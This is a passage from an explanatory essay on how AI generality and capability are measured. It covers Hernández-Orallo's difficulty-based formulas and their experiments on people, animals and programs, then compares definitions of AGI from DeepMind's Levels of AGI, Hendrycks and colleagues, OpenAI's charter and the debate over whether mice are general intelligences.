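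The researchers gave the same series to 12 programs. Two of them, which look for arithmetic progressions in the alphabet, reached capabilities between 11 and 12 but were less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult series based on such progressions but failed simple ones based on other patterns. These programs are the paper's clearest example of high capability without generality, because their design explains the gap. MagicHaskeller, a system that writes programs from examples and was not built for letter series, was in the middle of the human range on both measures.

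### Object recognition and the memory of rats

In the object-recognition data, the correlation was 0.92. The data came from another laboratory's experiment, which showed a distorted picture of an object, such as a zebra, for a tenth of a second, followed by two clear pictures to choose between. The experiment compared 1,472 people, five macaques and six neural-network designs. People were the most capable and the most general, and one of Google's networks came second on both measures.

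Hernández-Orallo and colleagues give several reasons to distrust this correlation. The data covered only a small range of difficulties, so the curve for a group that did well stayed high almost to the end of the scale and then dropped suddenly, which the formula counts as generality. The results were also averages over groups of very different sizes, and all the people together counted as one of eight data points. They say the set-up alone might have caused the correlation. They are less cautious in their discussion, where they attribute it to limited resources. A firmer finding is that people and macaques always succeeded on more than 60% of the easiest pictures, while none of the networks did.

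The fourth experiment reanalysed the results of 10 rats that had to tell a new smell from ones they had met before, with up to 72 smells in a session. Difficulty was the number of smells to remember. Researchers usually score this task by counting correct answers in a row from the start, which assumes that a rat performs well up to the limit of its memory and then fails. Most of the curves, however, were close to flat. Average normalised generality was 0.28, and the correlation with capability was 0.16. The rats' performance declined slightly and gradually, which gives little support to a fixed memory capacity, and the number of smells poorly predicted whether a rat would succeed.

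Guessing also distorts scores on two-choice tests, because an agent that guesses is right half the time. If agent A guessed on every task above difficulty 3, its capability would rise from 3 to 6.5 and its normalised generality would fall from 1 to 0.68, even though it knew no more than before.

### Games, apes and flowers

Many tests have no obvious measure of difficulty, so the researchers derived one from the results of other agents. In chess tournaments, they used the opponent's final score, so beating the champion was a hard task and beating the last-placed program was an easy one. For some of the video games, they set a series of thresholds for each game, such as doing better than a tenth or half of the other players. The table gives the main results, with correlations between normalised generality and capability in the last column.

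| Test | Agents | Mean normalised generality | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 496 people | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Letter series | 48 people, 12 programs | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Object recognition | People, macaques, 6 networks | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Odour memory | 10 rats | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Iris flowers, first difficulty measure | 419 classifiers | 0.75 | −0.32 |
| Iris flowers, second difficulty measure | 419 classifiers | 0.84 | 0.11 |
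| 2005 computer chess championship | 12 programs | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| 45 Atari games, human score as threshold | 23 AI systems, human reference | 0.88 | −0.01 |
| 45 Atari games, ranks as thresholds | 23 AI systems, human reference | 0.83 | −0.17 |
| 49 games from a general video-game contest | 23 AI systems | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| Physical reasoning | 53 orangutans | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| Primate Cognition Test Battery | People, chimpanzees, orangutans | 0.91 | 0.14 |

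The high averages near the bottom of the table are partly due to the method. An agent that beats half of the other players at a game has also beaten a tenth of them, so a curve built from such thresholds can never rise, and normalised generality can never be negative. This applies to the second Atari row and the three rows below it. Their averages are therefore not comparable with those for the mazes, where a person could fail the easy tasks and solve the hard ones.

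The correlations show whether agents lose generality as they become more capable. The psychologist Charles Spearman had noticed a similar pattern in people. In one of his comparisons, the average correlation between mental tests was 0.78 in a group of low ability and 0.47 in a group of normal ability. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found no notable sign of such a decline in agents, except in one of the flower results. But Spearman's law is about correlations between tests across a population, so their finding doesn't refute it in its original form.

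The formulas allow capability and generality to vary separately, and in most of these experiments one was a poor predictor of the other. Selection can still link the two. Hernández-Orallo's 2018 report describes a simulation of 200 agents with random results on 200 tasks, in which the correlation between capability and generality was −0.01. He then kept only the agents that had both succeeded on at least half of the tasks and used their effort economically, with harder tasks requiring more effort. Among the remaining agents, the correlation was 0.62. Evolution might select animals in a similar way, since solving two easy problems can take less effort than solving one hard problem and be just as useful.

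### How much depends on the difficulty scale

The two rows for iris flowers use the same answers from the same 419 programs, which had to identify the species of 150 flowers from four measurements. The first measure of a flower's difficulty is how many of the ten flowers most similar to it belong to another species. The second is the number of tests a decision tree needs to classify it. The correlation was −0.32 with the first measure and 0.11 with the second. The most capable program was a neural network on the first measure and a much simpler linear method on the second, and the most general program also changed.

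Changing the difficulty scale can change which agent is more capable, even if the tasks stay in the same order. Suppose we replace each difficulty in the example of agents A and B by its square root, so the scale runs from 0 to 3.16. A now solves everything up to 1.73, so its capability is 1.73. B still solves half of everything, so its capability is 1.58, and A is now more capable than B. To say that B is more capable, we have to know that the step from difficulty 8 to 9 is as large as the step from 1 to 2. Hernández-Orallo recognises this problem and prefers scales with a unit that can be added up, such as the resources that a solution requires.

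A difficulty scale based on human failure rates favours humans. If tasks count as hard because most people fail them, the typical person will do well on easy tasks and badly on hard ones, and will look general by construction. A machine that multiplies eight-digit numbers instantly but can't recognise a cup will seem to have strange gaps, though people would seem to have them on a scale based on the failure rates of such machines. The letter-series experiment avoids this circularity, but nobody has extended its measure to everything that people and machines do.

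### Perfect generality at the bottom of the scale

An agent that solves every trivial task and nothing harder counts as perfectly general. If A's limit were 0.1 instead of 3, its spread would still be 0. An agent that fails at everything also has a spread of 0, although calculating its normalised score would require dividing by 0. Hernández-Orallo noticed in 2019 that if generality meant even scores, an agent with uniformly terrible scores would count as general, and the new formula keeps this feature.

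In real data, a system can have low capability and high generality, or the reverse. In the 2015 computer chess championship, the program Fridolin had the lowest capability of the nine entrants, 0.62, and the highest generality, 2.28. Zappa won the 2005 championship by beating every opponent except the last-place program, with which it drew. That draw counted as a failure on the easiest task, and Zappa's generality, 0.28, was the third lowest of the twelve entrants. In the letter-series test, a program that always answered "a" scored higher on generality than similar programs because "a" happened to be the solution to a few easy problems.

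The researchers accept part of this on purpose. They want the concept to allow for a general system that isn't very intelligent, such as an assistant that can do a wide range of simple things but nothing else. But there may not be a wide range of things to do at the bottom of the scale. One scale in the 2018 report defines difficulty as the length in bits of the shortest solution. The number of possible solutions doubles with each step, so an agent that solves everything up to difficulty 3 needs at most 15 different solutions, while one that solves everything up to 10 could need 2,047. Both get a perfect score for generality because the formula measures whether an agent has gaps below its own limit. If generality instead means how wide a range of tasks an agent can do, the second agent is far more general.

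The score also applies only to the tasks in the test. The chess programs of 2005 had an average normalised generality of 0.73, more than twice that of the people in the maze experiment, though most of the programs presumably could only play chess. This score means that they usually beat weaker chess programs more often than stronger ones. Hernández-Orallo warns in the 2018 report that an AI system can be general within a test and highly specialised for it. Choosing the tasks therefore raises the same problem as listing domains.

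### Is this a theory of generality?

*If Anyone Builds It* says that we lack a formal theory of generality because we have no way to quantify challenges and environments. This criticism closely fits the 2021 paper. Its formulas give definite answers without comparing agents once somebody supplies a set of tasks and a difficulty for each, but the paper doesn't supply a universal set of tasks or scale of difficulty. It suggests that such a scale may be possible, with *Kt* as the main candidate.

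The experiments also measure only what agents can already do, not what they can learn. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues say their method could apply to learning if each task consisted of acquiring a new skill, but they leave this extension to future research. Difficulty would then depend on how much help the learner gets and what it already knows. A single scale of difficulty might no longer be enough, because some skills require others. For example, an animal that can't recognise food can't learn to search for it.

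### Keeping generality and dropping intelligence

Some researchers would keep the concept of generality but drop that of intelligence. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) argues that intelligence has no stable definition and that tests of it are poor guides to how useful a language model is. The paper compares models' results on ARC-AGI, a puzzle benchmark that grew out of Chollet's work, with their results on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. People did not reliably prefer the models that did better on the puzzles.

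On one analysis, testing for intelligence usually combines three assumptions: that we want systems to handle many tasks, that some fixed set of tasks can represent intelligence, and that a real inner property explains success. On this view, evaluation needs only the first. In the example given, three engineers each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The first trains the robot for whatever sports may come up. The second trains only for handball and badminton, and that robot fails at polo. The third searches for a general "athletic intelligence" and finds that the sports have incompatible requirements.

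Dhar and colleagues treat generality as a problem of *multitask learning*, in which a system learns several tasks together and can use what they have in common. Their main mathematical result is that testing on *n* independent tasks instead of one reduces the error in the estimated average by a factor of about √*n*, so with 100 tasks the error would be about a tenth as large. This is a good reason to test on many tasks, but it concerns only the precision of the average, which could be just as high for a model that is excellent at half of the tasks and useless at the rest.

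They also define generality in two incompatible ways. At first it is a model's average performance across tasks. Later they argue, as the 2021 paper does, that an average can't distinguish a model that fails on trivial tasks from one that fails on hard ones, and they redefine generality as one divided by the spread. But they use a different formula for the spread:

$$S^2 = \int_0^\infty (h-\bar h)^2\,\psi(h)\,dh$$

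Here *h̄* is the average difficulty of the model's successes. This formula measures how widely the successes are scattered, so a model gets a lower score for solving hard tasks as well as easy ones. On the scale from 0 to 10, a model that solved every task would have a generality of 0.11, lower than the 0.15 for agent B, which solves half of them. With the 2021 formula, the model that solved every task would have a spread of 0.

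The argument against an inner property called intelligence may be right, and it doesn't depend on this formula. But it is no reason to stop measuring capability, which the 2021 paper defines as the area under the curve, without assuming anything about what causes success. Agent A and a model that solves everything are equally general by the 2021 formula, but someone choosing between them would want to know that Agent A solves nothing above difficulty 3.

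### From one scale to eighteen

Hernández-Orallo's later work replaces the single scale with several. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, rates each test question on 18 scales. Eleven concern cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, and five concern areas of knowledge. The other two rate how unusual the question is and how much material it contains. *Nature* published a version of the study in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*.

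The scales start at 0, for no demand, and have no upper limit. A puzzle about what someone falsely believes may need level 4 in understanding other minds and level 0 in arithmetic. A language model rates each question using written instructions that define the levels. Zhou and colleagues rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in this way and gave them to 15 language models. They drew a characteristic curve for each model on each scale and took the model's ability on that scale to be the level at which it succeeded half the time.

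Separate scales show why a question is difficult, which a single number conceals. If an examiner puts ten simple additions into one question and requires all ten answers to be right, more agents will fail than on a single addition, but the arithmetic is no harder. The new method gives the longer question a higher rating for amount of material and the same rating for arithmetic. It also rates how easy a question is to guess, which matters for multiple-choice tests.

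A model's result is a profile of its levels on 18 abilities. Suppose a model has levels 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four of the scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. We can predict that the model will fail and explain that its second ability is too low. Profiles also differed among the 15 models. Larger models had higher levels of knowledge, while models trained to reason at length before answering gained mainly in logic, quantitative reasoning, abstraction and understanding other minds. A single score for generality would not have shown this difference. A drawback is that people again have to decide which abilities to list. Zhou and colleagues adapted most of theirs from an existing classification based on research into humans, animals and AI, and they designed the method so that others can add more.

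## Definitions of AGI that grade generality and capability

A profile of 18 abilities can describe a system without settling whether to call it AGI. A definition of AGI has to settle that by specifying how wide a range of tasks a system must do and how well it must do them. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), first released in 2023, treats these two requirements separately. All eight authors worked at Google DeepMind, including Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI two decades earlier.

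### Six principles for a definition

Morris and colleagues examined nine earlier definitions and related ideas, from the Turing test to OpenAI's charter, and drew six principles from them. The two that concern the scales are that a definition should require both generality and performance (their word for capability), and that it should mark stages on the way to AGI instead of a single endpoint.

Morris and colleagues also want a definition to cover what a system can do, not how it does it, so an AGI needn't be conscious or think like a person. Demonstrating an ability should be enough without deployment, because laws or safety concerns may keep a capable system out of use. The tests should use tasks that people value in real life, including ones that are hard to score. These tasks should be cognitive, not physical, and should include *metacognitive* tasks, such as learning a new skill or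 knowing when to ask for help, which they consider essential to generality.

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) say in *Unsocial Intelligence* that the exclusion of physical tasks is unexplained and that putting the mental above the physical is a value judgement. Morris and colleagues do note that most definitions leave physical tasks out and that robotics lags behind. That lag is a reason to expect machines to fail physical tests, but it doesn't justify dropping the tests. Morris and colleagues also concede that physical skills would make a system more general, so by their account a system can count as general without these skills and become more general by gaining them.

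### The levels

The scheme has two columns, narrow and general, and six rows. The examples date from 2023 and 2024, and many of the systems have since improved or disappeared.

| Level | Minimum performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not specified | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from around 1970 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
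| 2: Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson; language models on some tasks | None |
| 3: Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Exceptional | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaZero, Stockfish, the protein-structure program AlphaFold | None; this cell is superintelligence |

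Morris and colleagues originally called Level 4 "Virtuoso" but later renamed it. From Level 2 upwards, they compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, which for writing in English means adults who are literate and fluent in English. A program that answers legal questions better than 95% of all adults but only 30% of lawyers would therefore fall short of "Competent" at law.

"Levels of AGI" doesn't always follow this rule. It rates DALL-E 2 as "Expert" because the model's pictures are better than most people could draw, but the rule requires them to be better than those of 90% of people who can draw.

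Level 0 is for systems that aren't AI, however well they do their tasks. It includes calculators, which multiply better than any human, and Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small online jobs for pay.

### Why a weak chatbot can be an AGI

A system's overall level is the minimum level it reaches on most tasks. According to Morris and colleagues, the leading chatbots in September 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. They were placed in the general column because they could attempt a wide range of tasks, and in the row for Level 1 because their results were weak, a combination Morris and colleagues call "Emerging AGI".

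The requirement for the Emerging row is very low. An unskilled human can't translate Japanese at all, so even a poor translation program meets it.

The label "Emerging AGI" also departs from the opening description of AGI in "Levels of AGI" as a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. The paper describes "Competent AGI" as the best match for many earlier definitions. In this vocabulary, the 2023 announcement by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig that AGI had arrived is a claim that Emerging AGI had arrived. Someone waiting for Competent AGI could accept that claim without contradiction. This is the scheme's main advantage over a single threshold, but the ambiguity returns if people shorten "Emerging AGI" to "AGI".

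### Problems with the table

The table has only two values for generality, so it has no place for a system that is partly general. Siri can set an alarm, play a song and look up the weather, but it is in the same column as a program that only detects abusive comments.

The accompanying text does treat generality as a matter of degree, defining it as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a chosen level of performance. But this makes generality depend on capability. For example, a chatbot might be at the 60th percentile of skilled adults on three tasks out of ten and at the 20th percentile on the rest. It would be fairly narrow at the Competent level, which it reaches on three tasks, and general at the Emerging level, which it reaches on all ten.

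Language models appear in two cells of the table for this reason, and readers can easily miss one. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises Morris and colleagues as placing current systems at "Competent" narrow AI and at no level of genuine AGI. That summary matches the cell that covers language models on a few tasks but omits their rating as Emerging AGI.

An uneven system is also hard to label. A system might reach the 99th percentile on eight tasks out of ten and the 20th on the other two. It would be an Exceptional AGI if "most tasks" means at least 80%, but an Emerging AGI, three levels lower, if the threshold is 90%. Morris and colleagues decline to set the percentage, though they expect it to be very high and probably less than 100. They recommend that developers publish a system's mixture of levels along with its label, which would help more than any choice of percentage.

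The comparison with humans also leaves the table with no row for some AI systems less capable than an unskilled human. A program with exactly the mental abilities of a cat could learn new skills, so it might belong in the general column. But it couldn't write an essay or add up a bill, and an unskilled human would beat it at most of the tasks, which rules out Level 1. It doesn't fit Level 0 either, because that level is for things that aren't AI. AGI in the older sense does allow for a general system of low capability.

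Percentiles also don't measure difficulty. Any careful adult can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine can outperform everyone and be rated Superhuman at it. Morris and colleagues count tasks that no human can do, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals, as superhuman by definition, and suggest that Superhuman systems may be more general than those at lower levels because they can do such tasks. A crude thought-decoder and an excellent one would both be rated Superhuman, since each would outperform every human.

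The essay Keep the Future Human identifies two problems with the idea of a "human level". The first is that people differ enormously in their ability at any kind of mental work, and the second is that intelligence has many dimensions, which may not correlate in AI as they do in people. Percentiles address the first problem by specifying which human a system has to match. Addressing the second requires a separate result for each dimension.

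### A percentage of the way to AGI

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) starts from such a list of dimensions, taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results. The paper defines AGI as AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. Versatility corresponds to generality and proficiency to capability.

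Hendrycks and colleagues adapted tests designed for people to cover ten domains, each worth 10% of the total score. Some questions are very easy for humans, such as what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete. A system that scores 100% counts as AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues published scores for GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
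| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The separate scores show where a system is weak. Both models scored zero on storing new memories, which the tests check with requests such as recalling a conversation from the day before. But the total combines generality and capability again, so it doesn't show whether a system has a narrow range or a low level across all domains. A system with full marks in five domains and none in the other five would score 50%, and so would a system with half marks in all ten.

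Scores also vary within a domain. GPT-5 gets 6 points for hearing and speech. It earns full marks for recognising speech, two out of three for its own voice, and none for distinguishing the sounds within words, keeping a rhythm or judging music.

The total has one advantage over Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence. No domain can contribute more than 10 points, so extreme skill in one can't make up for failure in the rest. A system that proves new theorems scores no higher in mathematics than one that has only mastered school algebra, calculus and the other listed topics. A score of 100% is also unambiguous, because it requires full marks in every domain. That is a high standard for a human, too. An adult who never learned calculus would lose 2 points, and Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100% represents someone who has mastered everything in the tests, not just someone with a degree.

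Totals between 0% and 100% depend on how the ten scores are weighted. Counting memory storage twice would lower GPT-5's total to about 52%, while counting mathematics twice instead would raise it to about 61%. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable and that the total can mislead. For example, a system with full marks in everything except memory storage would score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the ten separate scores along with the total.

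Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, keeps a single total but makes it harder for strengths to compensate for weaknesses. If *s* with the index *i* is a system's score in domain *i*, the generalised mean is

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

When *p* = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores pull the result down further, and at *p* = 0, where the formula becomes the geometric mean, a single zero makes the result zero. Fourati averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-4's score from 27% to 7% and GPT-5's from 58% to 24%, where the 58% is an earlier version of GPT-5's total.

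These figures are sensitive to the treatment of zeros, which Fourati replaces with a tiny positive number. With GPT-5's final scores, the geometric mean is about 15% if we replace its one zero with a millionth of full marks, and about 39% if we use a hundredth. Fourati points out that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2, which were between about 10% and 18%, but percentages from different tests aren't directly comparable. Fourati's measure also still merges generality and capability, so a system that scored 24% in every domain would get the same 24% as GPT-5 despite having a very different profile.

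### Economic definitions

OpenAI's charter requires AGI to "outperform humans" at "most economically valuable work", which sets both a level of capability and a range of tasks. 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, counts the charter's requirement that the systems be "highly autonomous" as a third condition, and reports that people at OpenAI disagree about whether GPT-6 Astra has reached AGI.

Morris and colleagues leave autonomy out of their definition and grade it on a separate scale, because the owners of a very capable system may choose to use it only as a tool. The charter's autonomy requirement excludes systems that contribute to many jobs but can't finish them without help, so it partly concerns vertical generality, described in an earlier section.

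The charter's definition is ambiguous. Morris and colleagues think it best matches Exceptional AGI (the 99th percentile), but Competent AGI would be closer if "humans" means typical workers. "Most" could refer to occupations, hours or wages. The charter also uses the plural "systems" without specifying whether one system has to do all the work. Many narrow programs, each better than people at one job, might together meet the definition without any of them being general.

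The range of tasks that have economic value can also change while the machines stay the same. Offices once paid people to do sums by hand, but that work lost its economic value when calculators took it over. Morris and colleagues object that some abilities, such as emotional intelligence, may not have a clear economic value. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues see the focus on economic value as an assumption that other kinds of work are worth less.

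Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, finds that the charter's wording has stayed the same since at least March 2019, while OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft used other tests. Under the contracts, Microsoft would lose rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. A 2023 agreement reportedly set the threshold at systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to early investors, about $100 billion. This profit threshold sets no requirement for generality or capability, and Hendrycks and colleagues note that a narrow technology such as the iPhone can earn billions. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI. In April 2026 they agreed to terms that Willison reads as ending the clause.

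### DeepMind's ten cognitive faculties

In March 2026, DeepMind researchers, again including Morris and Legg, proposed a way to supply the tests that "Levels of AGI" lacked. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides general intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

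The researchers would test a system on tasks for each faculty, using questions that have never been public so that it can't have seen the answers in training. They would then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The result for each faculty is the percentage of people the system outperforms.

Burnell and colleagues keep the results for the ten faculties separate, so a reader can see how high a system's results are and how many faculties they cover. This distinguishes capability from generality better than the two-column table does. If a system were above the human median in nine faculties but below it in learning, they would conclude that it can't match the generality of human intelligence. They set no pass mark for AGI, and they think even a system at the 99th percentile in all ten would need further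 scrutiny.

The comparison group has changed since 2023. A program that beats 95% of all adults but only 30% of lawyers at legal questions would now do very well, but the earlier scheme would have rated it below Competent. Claims that a system has reached "the 50th percentile" can therefore describe quite different levels of ability.

Each faculty also still needs one overall score. Memory, for example, includes knowledge of law and medicine, recollection of particular events, and remembering to do something later. If the score is a simple average, success at some of these can hide a failure at another, as it did within Hendrycks and colleagues' domains. Burnell and colleagues suggest that a statistical model of the separate tasks might do better, and want every score to include an estimate of its uncertainty.

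The two lists of ten differ, even though both come from research on people. Hendrycks and colleagues include mathematics and speed. Burnell and colleagues list attention, metacognition and social cognition instead, and they measure speed separately because it depends partly on hardware.

Hendrycks and colleagues regard internet search as a workaround that can hide a weak memory, whereas Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system with its built-in tools. Burnell and colleagues concede that a history quiz then measures the system's ability to search rather than its memory, and they would at least give the human participants the same tools.

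Burnell and colleagues illustrated the method with three imaginary systems and graded no real ones. Many of the tests didn't exist yet. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Morris and colleagues had called learning and metacognition essential to generality, so the most important requirement in their general column was also among the hardest to check.

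The table below compares the definitions. The question about prompting in the third row comes from *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026).

| Definition | Generality required | Capability required | Left unstated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues: Emerging AGI | A wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills | An unskilled human's level or somewhat better on most of them | Which tasks, and what share counts as "most" |
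| Morris and colleagues: Competent AGI | The same | The median of skilled adults on most of them | The same, and how much skill makes an adult "skilled" |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | All ten cognitive domains | A highly proficient, well-educated adult's level in each | Whether it is enough to perform well when prompted |
| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | Better than humans | Which humans, how to count "most", and whether one system must do it all |
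| OpenAI's reported 2023 contract with Microsoft | None | None, apart from the ability to earn about $100 billion | What the systems must be able to do |
| Burnell and colleagues | Results for ten cognitive faculties | A percentile among adults with upper secondary education, with no pass mark | Which profile, if any, would amount to AGI |

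## Are cats and mice general intelligences?

Definitions that compare AI with people are of little use for judging whether a cat is a general intelligence, because a cat would fail almost every test they prescribe. Some writers nevertheless think that cats and mice are general intelligences, and that building an artificial mouse would be most of the work of building an artificial human. Others think that generality is what distinguishes people from other animals.

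### The argument from the mouse

In *cubefox's Shortform* (2024), the pseudonymous LessWrong writer cubefox also treats generality and intelligence as separate scales, and puts most animals near the general end. The argument is that animals have had to survive in varied and changing surroundings for hundreds of millions of years, and evolution would quickly have selected against narrow specialists. On this view, a chimpanzee is much less intelligent than a person but hardly less general, just as an early version of AlphaGo was worse at Go than the final one but no narrower.

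This evolutionary argument is shaky. Koalas have survived while eating little but eucalyptus leaves, so evolution doesn't always eliminate specialists. cubefox also counts insects as fairly general, but male jewel beetles have tried to mate with beer bottles, which suggests they recognise females by a few crude features.

In a later comment, cubefox argues from how brains work and ends with a prediction about AI:

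1. Animals constantly predict what they will sense next, react with movements, and learn when a prediction turns out wrong. This is called *predictive coding*.
2. They therefore deal directly with the physical world as it changes, whereas a language model takes in and produces text.
3. A mouse's brain doesn't seem very different from a human's in structure or function. It is just small.
4. So a mouse has the same general kind of mind as a person at a lower level of capability, much as a small language model has the same design as a large one.
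5. Anyone who built an artificial mouse mind could probably enlarge it, quite easily, to the human level and beyond.

cubefox concludes that superintelligence would soon follow a mouse-like AGI. Language models would not get there in the same way, because they learn to predict what people have written, and their progress should level off once their text is as intelligent as its writers. Sensory data comes from the physical world and has no such ceiling. If this is right, a robot with the mind of a mouse would be closer to superintelligence than a chatbot that can pass a law exam.

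### Does learning from the senses make a mind general?

Animals learn while they act, whether or not predictive coding correctly explains how. But a system can do this without being general. Adaptive noise-cancelling headphones predict a physical signal, respond almost instantly, and correct themselves when the remaining sound reveals an error. A mouse is more general because it can predict and do many more kinds of things, but cubefox gives no measure of how much variety is enough.

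Dealing directly with the physical world isn't enough to make something a general intelligence either. A robot vacuum cleaner moves around rooms full of chairs, cables and cats, but it responds to almost nothing about them except where they are.

These abilities do distinguish animals from present AI. IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) covers an October 2026 talk in Seoul by Yann LeCun, who now runs a company building AI for the physical world. LeCun pointed out that no car can yet drive itself under all conditions, though any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice. The teenager has already spent at least fifteen years learning how objects move, so the comparison overstates how quickly people learn to drive. But people also need less data to learn language, and *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that babies learn it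 much faster and more efficiently than language models do.

Efficient learning isn't the same as generality, and the evidence about human teenagers and babies doesn't show how general a mouse is.

Animals keep learning throughout their lives, while a language model's weights normally stay fixed once it is in use. This is the difference that matters most for cubefox's argument. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten attributes to the researcher Steven Byrnes the view that a system trained by imitation can't become a continual learner. The same commenter was impressed by the counterargument that AI companies are content to enlarge their present systems, but could all start looking for a new method at once if that stopped working. The obstacle might therefore not last long, even if Byrnes is right.

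### Is a mouse brain a small human brain?

A person has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 1,200 times as many as a mouse, which has about 70 million. Enlarging a design by that much can greatly change what it does, as it has with language models. OpenAI's GPT-3 had about 1,500 times as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as the first GPT model and could do many things that the first model couldn't.

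*what would it look like if it looked like agi*, a 2021 forum discussion, includes a fictional history of AI that relies on the same idea. Its narrator, looking back from 2031, explains that all animal brains work on virtually identical principles, so the large difference between a mouse and a person is mainly one of scale. The narrator treats a parameter as the equivalent of a synapse (a connection between neurons) and matches GPT-3 to a mouse and a network of 32 trillion parameters to a cat.

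The narrator also reports a fictional proof that no true general intelligence can be much smaller than a cat. When a reader questioned this, the writer replied that general intelligence is "possible at the cat level", but that a threshold near human intelligence also seemed plausible. A mouse would fall below either threshold. The writer and cubefox agree that scale explains most of the difference between animals and people, but cubefox counts a mouse as a general intelligence and the writer apparently doesn't.

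Brain size can't be the whole explanation, because elephants have larger brains than people. The fictional history attributes the elephant's larger brain to the demands of running its body, and proposes the ratio of brain size to body size as a better guide. But a mouse's brain makes up about as large a share of its weight as a human's does. To rank animals sensibly, we need a more complicated correction for body size or facts about how their brains are organised, and the claim that a mouse's brain is "just small" leaves out both.

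### Could someone simply enlarge an artificial mouse?

Even if the mouse's design is right, enlarging it might not be easy. In the same 2021 discussion, one participant advised people to count computation instead of parameters, since engineers can build networks far larger than they can afford to train. Another estimated that a network with a thousand times as many parameters as GPT-3 would need about a hundred times as much training, and so roughly 100,000 times the computation. The fictional history described an AGI with a quadrillion parameters by 2023. Nobody trained such a network, which would have cost trillions of dollars at the prices of the time.

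Collecting training data for an artificial mouse would also be slow. Developers can copy a billion pages of text quickly, but a robot gathers experience only as fast as things happen around it, unless its developers can simulate the world well enough to train it in the simulation.

A mouse mind may also not pass through anything like the human level as it grew. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject the idea that intelligence is a single line along which minds advance. They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others. An artificial mouse mind that grew more capable might navigate a burning building better than any firefighter but never learn to count, in which case it would be neither human-level AI nor a superintelligence.

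Nobody can test these possibilities yet, because no AI system with a mouse's abilities exists to be scaled up. *الذكاء الاصطناعي 'ليس ذكياً' ، فما هو التالي في الذكاء الاصطناعي؟* (الكرمي, 2026) reports that LeCun said in the summer of 2026 that no robot understands the physical world as well as a mouse does. His company is trying to build *world models*, systems that predict the consequences of actions in the physical world. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he raised about $1 billion for this and wants the models to understand the world as a child or an animal does. *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (Tech Times, 2026) says such models are still brittle and attributes the finding to preprints from LeCun's own circle.

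### Did language models level off?

cubefox's forecast about language models has fared badly. As evidence that progress was slowing, cubefox cited Orion, an OpenAI model whose results had disappointed, and other recent *base models*, which developers train only to predict text. But language models have since improved a great deal. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* finds that AI can now often complete huge software-engineering tasks if the results are easy to check. LeCun considers language models a dead end, but in Seoul he granted that they do very well at programming and mathematics.

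Much of the improvement came from training models to reason at length before answering. cubefox had discounted this method in advance, comparing it to teaching a person to think for longer instead of making the person more intelligent. That reply defends the narrow claim about base models but not the wider argument. If a model can solve harder problems by thinking for longer, it is more capable.

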